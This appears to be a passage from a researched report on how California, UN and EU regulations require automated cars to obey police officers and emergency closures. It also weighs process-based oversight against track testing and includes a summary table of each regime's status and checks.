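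### California's rules on police and emergencies

California's Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a uniformed officer's lawful signal. Because "wilfully" fits a human driver better than software, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, and new regulations make the company responsible for how an automated car drives.

According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, since 1 July 2026 an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that the argument that recording violations is enough has some merit. The record will be incomplete, however, because an officer in the middle of a busy junction may have no time to write a notice.

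California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that also require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order closing an area to automated vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

Such an order, known as emergency geofencing, doesn't depend on the car understanding a gesture or noticing police tape. It should work well for a large fire, but it can't help in the first minutes after a crash, before anyone has sent it. It also doesn't give the car a way out, so it wouldn't have freed the Waymo car that couldn't reverse along the freeway during the 2025 grass fire. Answering the telephone quickly doesn't ensure that the car leaves quickly either, as the three-minute delay in Dallas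 illustrates.

To get a permit for commercial service with ordinary cars, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit a safety case. The test miles provide little evidence about rare events. If a car meets an officer directing traffic once every 10,000 miles, each phase includes about five encounters. Even if the car handles all five correctly, its failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

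### The UN regulation and the duty to respond

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems, but neither was automatically binding on developers.

The first is a UN Regulation, under which an authority approves a vehicle type and other participating countries recognise the approval. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to those countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the draft fails if more than one-fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to put into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country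 can decline if it tells the UN forum why.

The main duty for unseen cases is to learn from operation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft technical regulation, which would require manufacturers to monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to authorities and use the findings to refine their list of hazards.

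The UN texts also address police officers, whom they include among "road safety agents". A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require "strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents". Its examples include instructions to pull over, to avoid a road and not to overtake, the last of which would fit a traffic break. Agents may give these instructions through means such as lights, sirens and written signs. Hand signals do not appear in the summary but may well appear in the full proposal.

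Delegates disagreed about how much help the ADS may have. The British text would allow remote intervention, or letting the officer drive the car. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make the ADS itself "always responsible for detecting and responding" to instructions. It would also delete the examples of remote intervention, because delegates were already discussing that subject separately. The difference would affect cars like the one in Phoenix that needed a remote assistant to leave the scene. Under the British text, the developer could rely on such help as part of complying with the duty, but under the other proposal it would have to show that the ADS can respond by itself. A later proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow the ADS to be switched off so that someone else can carry out the instruction.

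The general standard requires the ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to demonstrate this. They would have few figures on human drivers at officer-controlled junctions to compare with.

### EU type approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. Before a manufacturer can sell such a vehicle, an authority has to approve its ADS.

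The manufacturer must consider "critical scenarios", which include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". It describes in its application how it selected the scenarios. Meeting a new type of vehicle fits this category in principle, but the manufacturer will consider it only if someone thinks of it. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall level of risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar situations. If an authority applied this test only to overall risk, a car could pass despite being much worse than human drivers at obeying police officers.

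The duty to obey an officer also comes from traffic law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which most EU countries belong, requires road users to promptly obey officials directing traffic. Applicants for EU approval must document how they checked that the ADS respects traffic rules. A remote operator may not drive the vehicle but may confirm a manoeuvre while it is stationary, so an operator could confirm that an officer has waved a waiting car through.

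The EU has also limited registrations of these vehicles to 1,500 per type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment lifted the limit for automated valet parking in March 2026. Limiting registrations gives developers more time to find a fault before thousands of cars have it, but it also slows the collection of evidence about rare cases.

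### How authorities check compliance

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and UL documents | Voluntary | The developer's own review or an outside assessment |
| California regulations | In force, with some provisions phased in | Test mileage, safety case, data reports and police notices |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft | Safety management, safety case and reports from service |
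| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | An authority or its technical service assesses documents and tests |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a UN session report in which a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the UN regulations depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks.

Critics of this approach object that a good process doesn't prove that the car drives well. Waymo is a strong example, because an auditor in the summer of 2026 could have found monitoring, incident reviews and staged updates in place, yet its cars still entered closed lanes that autumn. Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules, but in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* he calls them the beginning of a regulatory framework "rather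 than the definitive validation" of the technology.

Defenders can reply that no finite list of tests can cover every unfamiliar situation. Once a regulator publishes a test with a strange vehicle, developers can train their systems on it, so the vehicle is no longer new to them. A high score may then be a poor guide to how the systems will handle the next strange vehicle. The models that did well on the usual simulator test, for example, mostly failed in unfamiliar roundabouts.

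This reply is convincing for vehicles that nobody has built yet, but much weaker for police-directed traffic, which every developer knows about. On a closed track, a regulator could have an officer stop a car, have a bus block the car's view of the officer, and check whether the car keeps waiting. A few hundred varied trials without error would put a useful upper limit on the car's failure rate under those conditions. A regulator could use such a test alongside process duties. China's representative told the UN working party that her country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.
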